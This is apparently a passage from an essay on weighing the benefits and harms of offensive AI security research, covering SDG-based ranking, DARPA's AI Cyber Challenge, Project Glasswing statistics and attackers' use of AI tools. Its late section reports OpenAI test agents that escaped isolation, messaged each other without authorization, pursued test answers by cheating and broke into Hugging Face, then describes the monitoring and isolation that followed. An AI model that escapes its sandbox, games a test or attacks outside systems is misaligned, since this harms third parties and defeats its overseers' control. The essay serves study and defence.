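A funder needs weights to decide which goal should give way to another, but the United Nations has declined to supply any. Its *Note to the reader* (2026) states that "all goals and targets are equally important".

That sentence doesn't even settle what equal weighting means, because the goals have different numbers of targets. Goal 7 (energy) has 5 targets and Goal 17 (partnerships) has 19, so the two weigh the same if every goal counts equally, but Goal 17 weighs almost four times as much if every target does. Among the three goals in Marinelli's paper, Goal 9 has 8 targets and Goal 16 has 12, so weighting targets equally would give Goal 17 nearly half the total, even though it added least to Marinelli's case.

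Marinelli had appealed to the greatest good. An assessor who set weights by that principle would have to compare the actual effects on people's lives, and the goals don't provide that comparison. Vinuesa and colleagues doubted that any single set of utilitarian principles would suit AI in complex societies.

A count of links to the goals also leaves out the size of each effect. A tool that prevents an afternoon of cancelled appointments at one clinic and a tool that keeps every hospital in a country open both support Goal 3, so they count equally. The grading by Vinuesa and colleagues doesn't help with this because it measures how good the evidence is, so a well-documented trivial benefit would score higher than a large one supported by a few anecdotes.

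Assessors could try to estimate the size of the benefits, but they would have little data. A 2019 Stanford workshop of more than 150 experts found little structured data on the use of AI for the SDGs (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020, *Measurement in AI Policy*). The economist Susan Athey told the workshop that researchers need short-term measures that predict long-term results, and warned that improving a short-term measure can make the long-term result worse.

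A ranking of offensive AI research could easily treat the number of flaws an agent finds as the benefit. Those flaws can be counted within weeks, while the desired result, fewer successful attacks, takes years to observe. If the agent finds flaws faster than maintainers can repair them, and the details leak, both the count and the number of attacks rise.

The goals also leave out the counterfactual effect. Each of the five groups that found the same NGINX flaws could have claimed a contribution to resilient infrastructure under target 9.1. A funder who added up those claims would count the same benefit five times.

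A defender of the SDGs could reply that they were never meant to measure benefit. They provide headings under which an assessor can enter estimates from elsewhere, such as hospital days saved under Goal 3 or hours of blackout avoided under Goal 7, each adjusted for what would have happened anyway. This is the best way to use them, and I think the only way that could produce a ranking. But the ranking would then depend mostly on the estimates, and someone would still have to decide how many hours of blackout are as bad as one lost hospital day.

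### Political influence and the 2030 deadline

Research by political scientists up to 2021 found signs that the goals had influenced governments, but mostly in their language. Governments cite the SDGs in policy documents, and most have reported on their progress to the UN. There is little evidence that they moved money because of the goals, and many focused on goals that matched their existing policies. Some companies did the same, which critics call "SDG washing".

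These findings weaken the claim that a ranking based on the SDGs would carry authority with governments, but a funder could still use the goals, because a measure can be accurate without being influential. The findings also suggest a likely abuse, in which a laboratory picks the project it already wanted and attaches goals to it afterwards. Making assessors choose the goals before they see the proposals would help prevent this too.

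Progress towards the goals has been poor. Of the 139 targets with enough data to show a trend, the United Nations classes 15% as on track or met and 21% as making moderate progress. Another 49% have made little or no progress, and 15% have fallen below their 2015 level. A funder might give extra credit for helping with targets that are going backwards. However, the data needed to identify those targets are most limited in some of the areas that matter here, including peace and justice, where measurement has improved much more slowly than in health or energy. The data may also get worse, because many national statistics offices depend on aid from wealthy countries, which fell by 23.1% in 2025.

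The SDGs also have a 2030 deadline, and a tool that a laboratory begins in 2027 might do most of its good or harm after that. Software flaws can easily outlast the goals. One of the NGINX flaws was as old as the SDGs, which were adopted in 2015.

The SDGs' 2030 end date is the least serious of the objections. Targets 9.1 and 16.a have no date in their wording, and people will still need reliable infrastructure after 2030. Discussions about what should follow the SDGs have begun, and governments could use them to add a target on cyber security. Until then, funders can write down the reason for a judgement ("keeps small hospitals open") as well as the goal number, so that they can carry the reason over to the next framework.

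### Two assessors and an exploit-writing agent

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of goals can matter. A funder has money for one of two projects. The first is an agent that writes exploits for newly reported flaws in common server software, so that maintainers can tell which flaws are dangerous and fix those first. The second is a tool that tests patches on old equipment in hospitals and power stations, where staff often delay updates for fear of breaking something.

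Two careful assessors score the projects, and both count what attackers would do with each project as well as what defenders would. They use the seven-point scale to describe each project's effect on a goal, although Nilsson and colleagues designed it for the effect of one goal on another. They agree on every fact and every score, and differ only in which goals they include. The first uses Goals 9, 16 and 17, as Marinelli does, and the second adds the goals on health, energy and inequality.

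| | Exploit-writing agent | Patch-testing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 9, infrastructure | +2 | +1 |
| Goal 16, institutions | +1 | 0 |
| Goal 17, partnerships | +1 | 0 |
| **First assessor's total** | **+4** | **+1** |
| Goal 3, health | −1 | +2 |
| Goal 7, energy | −1 | +1 |
| Goal 10, inequality | −1 | +1 |
| **Second assessor's total** | **+1** | **+5** |

The agent gets positive scores on the first three goals because large server operators patch quickly, so they gain more from its warnings than criminals gain from its exploits. The scores on health and energy are negative because hospitals and power stations patch slowly, so if the agent or its exploits leak, criminals can attack them before they patch. The score on inequality is negative because organisations with security staff can act on the agent's findings and poorer ones often can't.

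The first assessor scores the agent higher on all three goals, so it wins under any positive weights. The second finds that each project leads on three goals, so the ranking depends on the weights. With equal weights, the patch-testing tool wins. The agent wins only if Goals 9, 16 and 17 each count more than two and a third times as much as the others.

Neither list is neutral. The second assessor may be counting one harm, slow patching, three times. Averaging Goals 3, 7 and 10 into a single entry puts the agent ahead again, by 3 to about 2.3. Goals 9, 16 and 17 also overlap, and averaging those as well returns the lead to the patch-testing tool, by about 1.7 to 0.3, which is the third change in the order with no new information about either project.

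Still, only the longer list showed that the agent's value depends on how quickly hospitals and power stations can patch. In response, the funder could give the agent only to software maintainers, keep the exploits private for longer, or pay for the patch-testing tool first and the agent later.

### A checklist of who benefits

The SDGs are most useful for finding gaps like these. Theodorou and colleagues found gaps by the same method, even though their keywords had faults. None of the ten documents they searched directly addressed gender equality, and only Denmark's strategy explicitly mentioned terms connected with water or clean energy. A security funder who went through all 17 goals might notice that no proposal on the list would help a school, a water company or a clinic without IT staff.

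Theodorou and colleagues argued that if nobody can ensure that a system's net effect on society is positive, the most sustainable choice is not to develop it. For offensive AI that rule would be very strict, because hardly any project comes with such assurance. It would also ignore the danger of not going ahead, such as leaving hospitals with security flaws that an agent could have found. The rule also requires an estimate of the net effect, which the Sustainable Development Goals don't supply. A funder would have to get it from evidence about attacks prevented and attacks made possible.

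## How much has offensive AI research helped defenders?

An assessor can measure the benefit to defenders by counting flaws found, flaws patched or attacks prevented. Each measure is better than the one before but harder to obtain, because even an installed patch prevents an attack only if someone would otherwise have exploited the flaw. Figures for flaws found are plentiful, a few projects have figures for flaws patched, and nobody has a figure for attacks prevented.

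### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The most controlled evidence comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. Teams had to build systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the competition's design from the organisers' records and the teams' code.

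The final ran for about 143 hours, and the teams could not touch their systems while it ran. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real programs, some of them important to hospitals. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones, so that the language models could not recall the answers from their training data.

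The competition's scoring rewarded repairing flaws more than finding them. A patch earned three to six points, while a proof that a flaw existed, meaning an input that made the program misbehave, earned one or two. Late answers earned less than early ones, and teams with many wrong answers lost points. A patch had to leave the program working, and the organisers tested it against every team's proofs.

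According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. A patch took 45 minutes on average. The systems also found 18 real flaws and produced 11 patches for them, all in Java programs. They produced no patches for the six real flaws in C programs.

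DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared it with the rewards that companies pay people for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. This comparison makes the AI systems look cheaper than they were, because the $152 is the cost of any scored success, including a correct verdict on someone else's bug report, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The seven teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that they patched. That figure excludes two years of development, for which DARPA paid the top three teams $8.5 million in prizes. But it may overstate what a company would spend to run such a system, since all seven teams were solving the same tasks and a company would need only one system.

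Finding flaws that nobody had planted was a harder test for the systems. DARPA offered the finalists another $1.4 million to find and fix flaws in important programs. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, and had earned $830,000. Theori's entry became Xint, the product that later found the NGINX flaws.

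### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for vulnerabilities. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated company network. Anthropic also ran it on more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the results for the open-source projects as of 22 May.

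| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected, any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical, reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Most of this decline comes from the amount of human work at each step. Six outside security firms did nearly all of the checking, which meant reproducing each flaw, judging its severity and writing a report. They had checked 28% of the findings that looked serious. False alarms explain little of the decline, because nine in ten of the checked findings were real, though the model had overestimated the severity of nearly a third of the real ones.

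(The 530 are not simply a subset of the 1,587. Some maintainers had asked for reports without waiting for a check, and Anthropic had sent 1,129 of these, of which the model rated 175 high or critical.)

Anthropic gave three reasons why only 75 flaws had patches. First, maintainers by convention get 90 days before the finder publishes a flaw, and much of that time remained. Second, some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had to look for the fixes itself. Third, maintainers had more reports than they could handle. Several told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down.

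### The count in November

Later figures make it possible to test these reasons. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 629 patched flaws by 2 November. That number covers all severities, so the right baseline is the 97 that the dashboard showed in May, not 75. Coopersmith (2026) passed on the May figure to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

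| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The early date explains only part of the shortfall. The patched share doubled with more time, but the 90 days for everything reported by 22 May ran out in August. Even if all 629 patches were for those first 1,596 reports, about 60% of the reports would still have had no known patch in November. The true share may be somewhat lower, because Anthropic has since found that many of its reports were duplicates.

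The second reason has held up. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, the security company VulnCheck (2026) counted 217 fixes, about a third of Anthropic's figure of 629. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, traced the difference to how fixes were counted. VulnCheck used the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public list, while Anthropic's figure includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. Maintainers evidently often fix flaws without answering, and the true number of fixes may be higher than 629.

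The overload has worsened. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check. In October Anthropic began offering a scanning service that sends unchecked reports to projects that ask for them. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that Anthropic did this because it had over 29,000 suspected flaws and had been able to review only about 6,000. *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with verified reports and acknowledges that many do not.

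Unchecked reports have taken up the time of the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In May their lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, spent hours on five findings labelled "confirmed" and was left with one low-severity flaw. According to VulnCheck, curl rejected 19 of 34 later reports from the scanner, rated six as low severity and had yet to decide on nine. On 26 October curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws, citing an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

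### Owners who repair their own code

Mozilla had a very different experience with the same model. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Mozilla ran the search itself, employs people who know the code, and could release the fixes in its next version. The licence doesn't explain the difference, because Firefox is open-source too.

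Companies that scan their own programs have also patched vulnerabilities quickly. In three weeks, customers of a commercial Anthropic product used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributed the speed to these firms fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. These totals don't show how serious the flaws were, and outsiders can't check most of them. Still, they suggest that Glasswing's open-source figures understate how much the model helped defenders overall.

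More careful reporting seems to help volunteers as well. KIberblick's publisher runs its own small AI search for flaws, which checks every finding and attaches reproducible evidence before a maintainer sees it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Fifteen projects are too few to prove much, and they may have had unusually responsive maintainers. Paying for the repairs is another approach. Red Hat, a Linux supplier, had fixed 400 open-source flaws through its Lightwell project by October (Poireault, 2026, *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*).

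Two projects with equally good flaw-finding agents can differ greatly in benefit. A project that also provides people to check findings and write patches may do more good than one that doesn't, even if its model is weaker.

### Schneier's objections

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, was unimpressed by the May figures. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called the project "a fantastic PR move" and pointed out that almost none of the flaws had a patch. He thought there was "something fishy" about the data and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos was better at finding vulnerabilities than other models.

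His point about patches still largely holds. Twelve per cent is more than "almost none", but the number of reported flaws without a known fix has tripled since May.

Anthropic has partly answered him about the missing details. It had a reason to withhold them, because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. For each finding, its list includes a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the full report. When Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. By November the dashboard named flaws in OpenSSL, PostgreSQL, NGINX and the Linux kernel, among others, so outsiders could examine those. They still can't examine the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and patch quietly.

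Anthropic's vulnerability figures are more confusing than fraudulent, and critics have misread them. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, took about 1,650 entries marked "duplicate" as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a bug that matches another of the company's own findings. The headline accuracy of 94.2% is also easy to misread, because it covers only the 17% of findings that outside firms reviewed and includes real bugs that maintainers already knew about or don't intend to fix.

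Whether Mythos finds flaws better than its rivals is still unclear. AISI's tests showed it was ahead at carrying out attacks in April, but that is a different skill. Mozilla's tenfold increase compares two versions of the browser, examined at different times. Most of the year's discoveries came from elsewhere. VulnCheck could attribute only 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that the finalists in DARPA's competition had been living in this world "for a while now". If he is right, much of what Glasswing found would have been discovered later without it.

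Schneier doesn't dispute that something has changed. In November, *AI Vulnerability Finding* (Schneier, 2026) quoted a comment about the surge in critical bugs and added, "It is a new world out there."

### A hundred thousand vulnerabilities

Most publicly disclosed vulnerabilities receive a number in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). VulnCheck's count of CVEs for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, up from 48,150 in all of 2025, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI-assisted searches. Google's monthly figures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Greig's *Google* (2026).

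Most of these flaws were already in the software, so a higher count means that defenders know about more of them. Each disclosure also creates work for everyone who runs the program, including people who will never be attacked through it. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its monthly release in July, and that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. A ranking that credits an agent with the flaws it finds should also count this work against it.

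Volunteers who maintain open-source software have no contractors to call on. After critical flaws in the programming language PHP caused an emergency in October, OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, argued in *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) that such security needs sustained investment beyond the immediate fixes. Anthropic had announced a $35 million fund for this work in August. The pressure may also ease. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, saw signs in early November that the surge of AI-prompted patches had peaked, though his view comes from one project and the annual total can't confirm it yet.

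Patches can themselves cause damage. Within about a week in mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US aviation regulator and the National Security Agency (NSA). The aviation failure grounded aircraft for hours. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* that banks and the NSA traced outages to hurried repairs of flaws found by AI. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) wrote more cautiously in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. Microsoft blamed its outage partly on a failure during a server upgrade.

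The US government said it had no indication that the outages were connected or that criminals had caused them. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the country was "not under systemic attack" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*). Hurried patching probably caused some of the outages, but nobody has published an account that separates these from the ordinary failures that large systems had before AI. To attribute the outages to offensive AI research, an assessor would need to know how many occur in a normal November.

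### Who gains

The first companies with access to Mythos Preview included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). These firms already had some of the best security staff in the world, but there is a good case for choosing them because billions of people use their products. A village clinic whose staff have never heard of Glasswing is safer when its browser updates automatically. Fixing open-source components has a similar benefit, because makers of industrial and medical equipment build them into their devices.

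Access has since widened. Glasswing added roughly 150 organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that customers of its security product could use the successor model. Price remains an obstacle. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits, the runner-up in DARPA's competition, said companies might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on a search with Claude without realising it, and get little for the money. The systems built for the competition are free to download and cheaper to run.

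Operators of critical infrastructure have been slow to adopt the systems despite their low cost. DARPA has been introducing operators to the competition teams, but Theori had signed agreements with "fewer than five". Some operators did not see how the systems would work with their equipment, some trusted their own staff, and others were interested but could not get permission. Many run customised machines on which patches are hard to test or impossible to install. The most valuable part of the research for them may be the software that checks whether a patch works, which the teams had to build because DARPA scored patches so highly.

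The best success so far has been in hospitals. Trail of Bits worked with the US health department to search medical devices for flaws, and says the project has fixed many. It had to build an entirely new system because software in these devices usually comes in compiled form, which language models read less well than source code. Progress on web servers and browsers therefore doesn't automatically carry over to devices like infusion pumps, so work on them has to be funded deliberately.

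Discovering a flaw can benefit defenders overall but leave organisations that patch late worse off. Once a patch is public, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed, and criminals have begun to use AI for this. A company that installs the patch the same day benefits, but a water utility that takes six months may have been safer while nobody knew about the flaw, unless an attacker would soon have found it independently.

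This probably describes many organisations in poorer countries, which have fewer security staff and more old equipment, though nobody appears to have measured it. The dashboards count flaws by project and severity, but do not show where the affected machines are or when their owners update them. Anthropic warns that its patch figure does not show that users have widely installed the patches.

### Attacks prevented

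Only a small share of vulnerabilities are ever used in a known attack. VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4% for 2026, and it has stayed steady as disclosures doubled. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a share of about 1% in July for flaws found by AI. Attackers have used two of the 442 AI-found flaws that VulnCheck credited to Anthropic.

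VulnCheck treats the last figure as evidence that the flaws were of little use to attackers. But the figure would also be low if the flaws were useful to attackers and maintainers repaired them before any criminal learned of them, which is what defenders hope for. A funder can't tell from the figure which of these happened.

As a rough calculation, if attackers would have used 1.4% of the 629 flaws that maintainers patched after Glasswing's reports, the project prevented the use of about nine. The true number could be lower, since other people might have found and fixed the same flaws. It could also be higher, because Anthropic concentrated on serious flaws in important software, and because the 1.4% comes from a world in which patches already stop some attacks. The number of attacks prevented could differ from the number of flaws, since one flaw in a web server could let criminals into thousands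 of companies, while another might affect a single machine.

Individual cases of offensive AI research preventing an attack are rare. The closest is the SQLite flaw that Google's Big Sleep helped to find when only attackers knew of it. Anthropic also reported that Mythos helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had broken into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. However, the model was detecting fraud, so the case is weak evidence about the value of research on finding and exploiting flaws.

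Comparing organisations that had early access with those that didn't would be misleading, because Anthropic picked companies that were already well defended and are unusually attractive targets. For a fairer test, a scanning service could randomly choose which eligible projects to examine first, then record how often attackers exploit flaws in each group over the following year. Because attackers ever use about one flaw in a hundred, the trial would need many thousands of flaws to detect a difference, and it would miss every break-in the victims failed to notice.

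## How much harm has offensive AI research done?

Attacks that happened leave victims, so they should be easier to count than attacks that were prevented. Investigators can often show that an attacker used AI, but much less often that a particular piece of research made the attack possible.

Research on AI can lead to harm in three ways. Attackers may misuse a general AI product, such as a coding assistant. They may reuse a tool or finding that researchers released. The research itself may also damage somebody's systems with no attacker involved.

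### Misuse of general AI products

In November 2025, Anthropic described a September espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-backed group. The spies had used the company's AI coding tool against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, government and chemical manufacturing, according to XBOW (2025), which sells AI security testing. They pretended to be doing legitimate security work and supervised the model while it did most of the hacking. Cyberwarzone's *GTG-1002*, named after the campaign's label, notes that people approved the step from finding a weakness to exploiting it. Anthropic said only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

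Attackers relied on AI more heavily in 2026. In May, Google reported that a criminal group had used an AI model to find a flaw and write an exploit for it. The Next Web reported that the group had planned to use the exploit on a mass scale, but Google discovered the flaw and worked with the software's maker before the group could do so. CyberInsider reported that another criminal, using a team of AI agents, took less than six hours to build and launch a large operation to steal login details. Cisco Talos, the research arm of a network equipment maker, described a Chinese-speaking criminal group that directs AI agents on web servers it has already broken into.

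The widest damage came from two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. Attackers were already exploiting them in late August, before a patch existed. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that within a day of disclosure, security researchers had used language models to write working exploits, and that four days after disclosure, a new campaign hit hundreds of organisations. In one of them, the attackers controlled the whole network within minutes. The security company GreyNoise believed that language models had helped write this campaign's exploits, but that is an inference.

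We can learn little about offensive research from these cases. Anthropic built its coding tool to write software, and AISI thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of such general skills. Some of that ability may come from training on hacking tasks, but nobody outside the labs can tell how much.

### Google's count of exploited flaws

Individual cases can't show whether attacks are becoming more common. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (30 September 2026) examined statistics on disclosed and exploited security flaws. It concluded that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of disclosure and exploitation, as well as the types of flaws that people find. SecurityWeek reported that flaws discovered by AI are more likely to let an attacker run commands remotely on someone else's machine.

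Google also counts the zero-days that attackers are known to have exploited. The count averaged eight a month in 2025 and 11 earlier in 2026, then reached 22 in August, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026).

The number of flaws disclosed each month also doubled between January and August, which makes these figures look less dramatic. Attackers exploited about two zero-days for every thousand disclosed flaws, both early in the year and in August. The ratio for 2025 was similar, with 90 exploited zero-days over the whole year. Attackers' discoveries have therefore grown about as fast as everyone else's. That doesn't help the victims, because attackers still have twice as many flaws to use.

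The count can't show how much of the increase is due to AI. Investigators usually learn of an exploited zero-day from what an attacker did to a victim's machine, which seldom reveals how the attacker found the flaw. Defenders with better tools may also be catching attacks they would once have missed. August is a single month, and two of its 22 zero-days are probably the PaperCut flaws. The timing fits the spread of capable models, but even if AI caused the whole increase, the count wouldn't show whether attackers used commercial chatbots or research tools.

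### Tools built for testers

Attackers were reusing published hacking tools long before AI agents existed. In 2020 Paul Litvak of the security company Intezer searched malware samples and incident reports for signs of 129 open-source offensive tools. He found that groups of every kind, from petty criminals to state-backed spies, had adopted them.

ARTEX is the best-documented AI tool that was released for legitimate use and then adopted by attackers. A developer published it on GitHub in July 2026 for penetration testing. The user describes a goal in ordinary language and AI agents carry out the steps. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that attackers were using it by August and lists victims in finance, government, health care, energy and several other sectors. Attackers used it to steal personal information about some 67,000 people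 from South Korean financial institutions. In another case they compromised customers of a cloud backup service, which gave them access to more than 2,250 other customer accounts. In some intrusions, they gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

The developer denied responsibility for these crimes and took the code down on 8 October, but copies kept spreading (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). A commercial version is also available. In early November, researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the open internet. Some probably belong to legitimate testers, and the count misses panels behind firewalls, so the number of attackers could be higher or lower than 1,600.

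Attackers also abused another testing tool, CyberStrikeAI. Its owner, ThreatBook, then discontinued it, but independent copies remain available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). Anyone ranking a proposal for an open-source tool should therefore assume that publication is permanent.

It is less clear how much of the damage to blame on ARTEX, because it contains no AI model of its own and users must connect it to one, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and showed no visible resistance to requests presented as penetration testing. These attacks therefore combined a released tool with a general-purpose product, and the tool mainly added convenience. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) warned that such frameworks lower the skill an attacker needs, and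 the FBI wrote that they let people with minimal expertise attack many targets at once.

Google has seen attackers use other public tools. One intruder used the framework CAIRN against the US aerospace sector, and another spent more than a month scanning organisations in Asia with a modified version of PentAGI. But not every attacker needs a specialised framework. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked campaigns in which attackers' AI agents worked with standard tools.

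### A false alarm and an unknown origin

Research prototypes are sometimes mistaken for real attacks. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. (Ransomware locks a victim's files and demands payment to release them.) The program was a prototype by academics at New York University, who had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malware, while testing it. ESET had suspected that it was only a demonstration and knew of no victims, and the university said it would not work outside the laboratory.

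The direct harm was therefore close to zero. The academics also described their design in a paper that criminals can read, but nobody has publicly linked it to an attack. The episode matters more as a warning that early reports of new AI threats may count research as attacks, since a security company mistook a university's experiment for criminal malware.

In 2026, Google discovered a real attack by an AI system, but the attack's origin is unknown. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the system, which Google's researchers named exploit_agent and found on a server that attackers had left exposed. It watched for patches to popular web software, worked out which flaws they repaired, and wrote and launched exploits automatically. Otto reported that Google believed this was the first cyberattack without a human at any stage. Two months earlier, Google had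 said it knew of no such system in use against real targets.

Data on the server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Comments in the code were in Russian, but Google didn't name a group or a state. Faisal (2026) reported in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* that Google now puts the realistic time for patching an internet-facing system at about 24 hours, and few organisations patch that fast.

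It is not known whether exploit_agent drew on published research. Neither Otto nor Riley connects it to a paper or a public project. Google identified CAIRN and PentAGI by name in other attacks, so it would probably have recognised a plain copy of a well-known tool, but ideas are much harder to trace than code. The builders may have read academic work on automatic exploit writing, or they may have automated the old practice of comparing a program before and after a patch, which attackers already did by hand. An assessor shouldn't count this case as harm from research or as evidence that research is harmless.

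### The test that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous system was responsible but not which model it used. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been running a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym.

ExploitGym is structured as a capture-the-flag exercise. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company never meant to release, and a smaller share came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were supposed to work separately and without open internet access, but they got around both restrictions by exploiting an internal service that supplied them with software.

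OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August, from which most of these dates come.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents get onto the internet through the internal service, and an OpenAI team notices some of this |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the ExploitGym test, and they advise that it need not stop |
| 4–6 July | The agents overload the service; OpenAI discovers that they had taken control of it and rebuilds it |
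| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 19–21 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to the cause, and it informs Hugging Face and then the public |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its network, and copied four private code repositories and some other private data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had to piece together more than 17,000 recorded events to understand the attack. The agents took far less than their access allowed because they were only looking for the answers to the test, which they guessed Hugging Face might hold.

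OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives several reasons for this behaviour. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages to each other. The research model's training had rewarded persistence, and sometimes cheating. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed that against its goal. Many agents already had the hidden answer but carried on because they wrongly believed that the scoring required more, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

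### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed ExploitGym from use, stopped all work with the research model and locked its weights away. It also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs until late August. Its lasting changes fall into three groups:

- **Isolation.** Risky code must run in a separate virtual machine behind two independent network barriers, and most routes from research systems to the internet are closed.
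- **Monitoring.** Automated monitors read the models' reasoning and actions during training and testing. When staff receive a severe alert and can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work.
- **Training.** OpenAI now penalises cheating and unauthorised access more consistently, and has set thresholds at which staff must step in.

OpenAI calculates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company also built a test from ExploitGym's hardest tasks, with tempting targets outside the assignment. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went for those targets in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but the company designed the test around an incident it had already studied in detail.

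The rule about pausing may matter more than the monitors. OpenAI had warnings in May, June and early July, but continued the work each time. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that after the outage, the company believed it had fixed the problem. Its staff had repaired the flaw they knew about, but those leading the response didn't realise that agents in separate tests had been cooperating, and the agents soon found another way out.

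This case has the clearest connection to research, because the break-in would not have happened without the test, whereas a criminal deprived of ARTEX might have found another tool. Nobody misused ExploitGym, so the idea of misuse risk does not cover what happened. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* rated agents that solve such challenges as generally low risk and focused mainly on the danger of criminals obtaining them. An assessor following that approach would have missed the danger of running the agents at all, so a ranking needs to assess accidents separately from misuse.

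### How good the evidence is

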